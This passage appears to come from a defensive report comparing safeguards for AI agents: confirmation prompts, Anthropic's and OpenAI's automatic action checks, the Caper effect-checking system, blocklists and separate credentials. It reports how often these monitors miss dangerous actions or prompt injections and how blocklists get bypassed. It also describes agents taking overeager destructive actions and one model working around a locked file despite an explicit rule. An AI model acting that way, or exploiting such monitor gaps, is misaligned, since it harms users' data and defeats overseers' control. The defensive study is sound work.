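User confirmation may also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence and 7 of 27 (26%) with confirmation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited for an answer or that the user refused a step the task needed. With data-flow tracking, the same model completed 18 of 27 tasks (67%).

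These figures come from different sets of rebuilds, so they don't isolate the effect of confirmation on task completion. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than with no defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 (78%) with confirmation and 154 of 234 (66%) with no defence. Running the same tasks with and without each defence would give a fairer estimate.

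### What an automatic permission check can see

Anthropic's permission check uses a broader threat model than most defences. It covers dangerous actions that an agent might take because of overeagerness, an honest mistake, a prompt injection, or a harmful goal of the model's own. It responds to all four by blocking the action.

The check's design still involves a choice between threats. The model that judges each action receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Hiding tool output prevents an instruction on a web page from influencing the judge directly, but it also hides ordinary warning signs. In the Replit rebuild, there is a note in a project file that the tests share the live database, but the agent reads that file through a tool. The judge would receive only a request to repair a search feature and a command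 to run the tests, which would look reasonable.

Anthropic has since restored some of this context in a form that is harder for an attacker to manipulate. It says the judge now receives facts such as whether a repository is public and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. A similar check could identify which database a test suite uses.

How many dangerous actions the check misses depends heavily on the test:

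| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| An outside test cited in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* | Up to 81% |

The outside test also found that 36.8% of actions never reached the judge. This is probably because Anthropic lets agents edit files inside the project folder without a check, assuming the user can review and reverse those edits. The 81% shouldn't replace Anthropic's figures, since a test full of ambiguous requests will produce more misses than a sample of obvious dangers. But customers whose requests are often vague may get much less protection than they would expect from the 89% figure.

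The 17% is also uncertain, since it represents about nine missed actions and has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Ajar* (2026) found a related weakness when researchers put the instruction for a tool call in the user's message, as the check allowed every call they tried. Allowing these calls is reasonable if the user wrote the message and knew the consequences, but it offers little protection to a user who asks for something harmful by mistake.

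Anthropic could catch more overeager actions by blocking more actions overall. The judge's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage reviews those blocks, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. For an agent that takes 1,000 ordinary actions a day, the first stage alone would raise about 85 false alarms, and the two stages together about 4. A hospital might accept more interruptions than someone building a hobby website.

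Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its check against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models that used the check. This is weak evidence that the check helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the newest Claude models without it. OpenAI's equivalent, automatic review, made a clearer difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review, so the current rate may differ.

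### Judging a command by its effects

Any check that only reads commands can miss their hidden effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a command that normally deletes temporary files. A project's own settings determine what it deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which network connections it attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

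On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites files, and paired each with a harmless version. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for the existing systems, and blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. Wu and colleagues designed this second benchmark around hidden effects, which favours a system that observes effects. The SABER result is therefore stronger evidence, although each system ran each task only once.

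Caper works the same way whether an attacker or a mistake caused a deletion, so it is useful under either threat model. Its main limit is that it can undo only changes inside the isolated copy. It therefore blocks outgoing connections, so a command that contacts a remote live database would show up as a failed connection instead of a list of deleted customers. Many of the most damaging actions, such as payments and changes to cloud systems, have effects that no local copy can reproduce.

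### Planning only for accidents

A team can also make the opposite mistake. If it has only seen agents delete files by accident, it may ban the commands that caused those deletions and consider the problem solved. An attacker can reach the same result with a different command. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 real lists of banned commands, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the technique.

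The adaptive variants in Wang and colleagues' rebuilds exposed the same weakness in checks on tool calls. Backups that protect only against mistakes are similarly weak, because an attacker with a stolen administrator's password may look for them.

Lists of banned commands are weak against accidents too, because an agent under pressure to finish may look for another route even without an attacker. In Lim and Neo's audits, Kimi K3 sometimes worked around a locked file despite an explicit rule. Credentials that don't permit deleting the database prevent the deletion however the command is worded, whether it comes from an attacker or from the agent itself.

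Defences designed to stop attackers can also fail. Wang and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training). A team that buys an injection detector should still assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what a compromised agent can do.

### Choosing under uncertainty

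Keeping production credentials separate and backups out of the agent's reach works best across threat models, because neither defence depends on recognising bad intent or a bad decision. Separate credentials require some engineering, and somebody still has to handle tasks that change the live system. Backups need storage and regular testing, and they don't prevent leaks. Data-flow tracking can stop many leaks, whether an attacker or the user's own request causes them, but somebody has to define which data may go where. Asking a person to confirm actions is most useful for a few irreversible ones, such as large payments, because frequent prompts tire the person answering them.

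A team can compare these options by estimating how much loss each one prevents:

Value of a defence = sum over failures of (expected loss × share of that loss prevented)

The invented company expects to lose $20,000 a year to harm within granted permissions and $100,000 to prompt injection. In this example, an injection detector prevents 80% of the injection losses and none of the others. Separate credentials prevent 60% of the losses within granted permissions and 40% of the injection losses, because an agent hijacked by injection can't reach the live system either.

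| Defence | Value if injection costs $100,000 | Value if injection costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| Separate production credentials | $12,000 + $40,000 = $52,000 | $12,000 + $4,000 = $16,000 |

The detector is worth more than separate credentials if the company's estimate is right, but less if injection is actually ten times less costly. The estimate came from only two incidents, so an error of that size is possible. Separate credentials are the safer first purchase because such an error would reduce their value by about two thirds, compared with nine tenths for the detector. A company whose agent reads strangers' email and holds customers' financial records has better reason to trust the higher estimate, and could justify paying for both.
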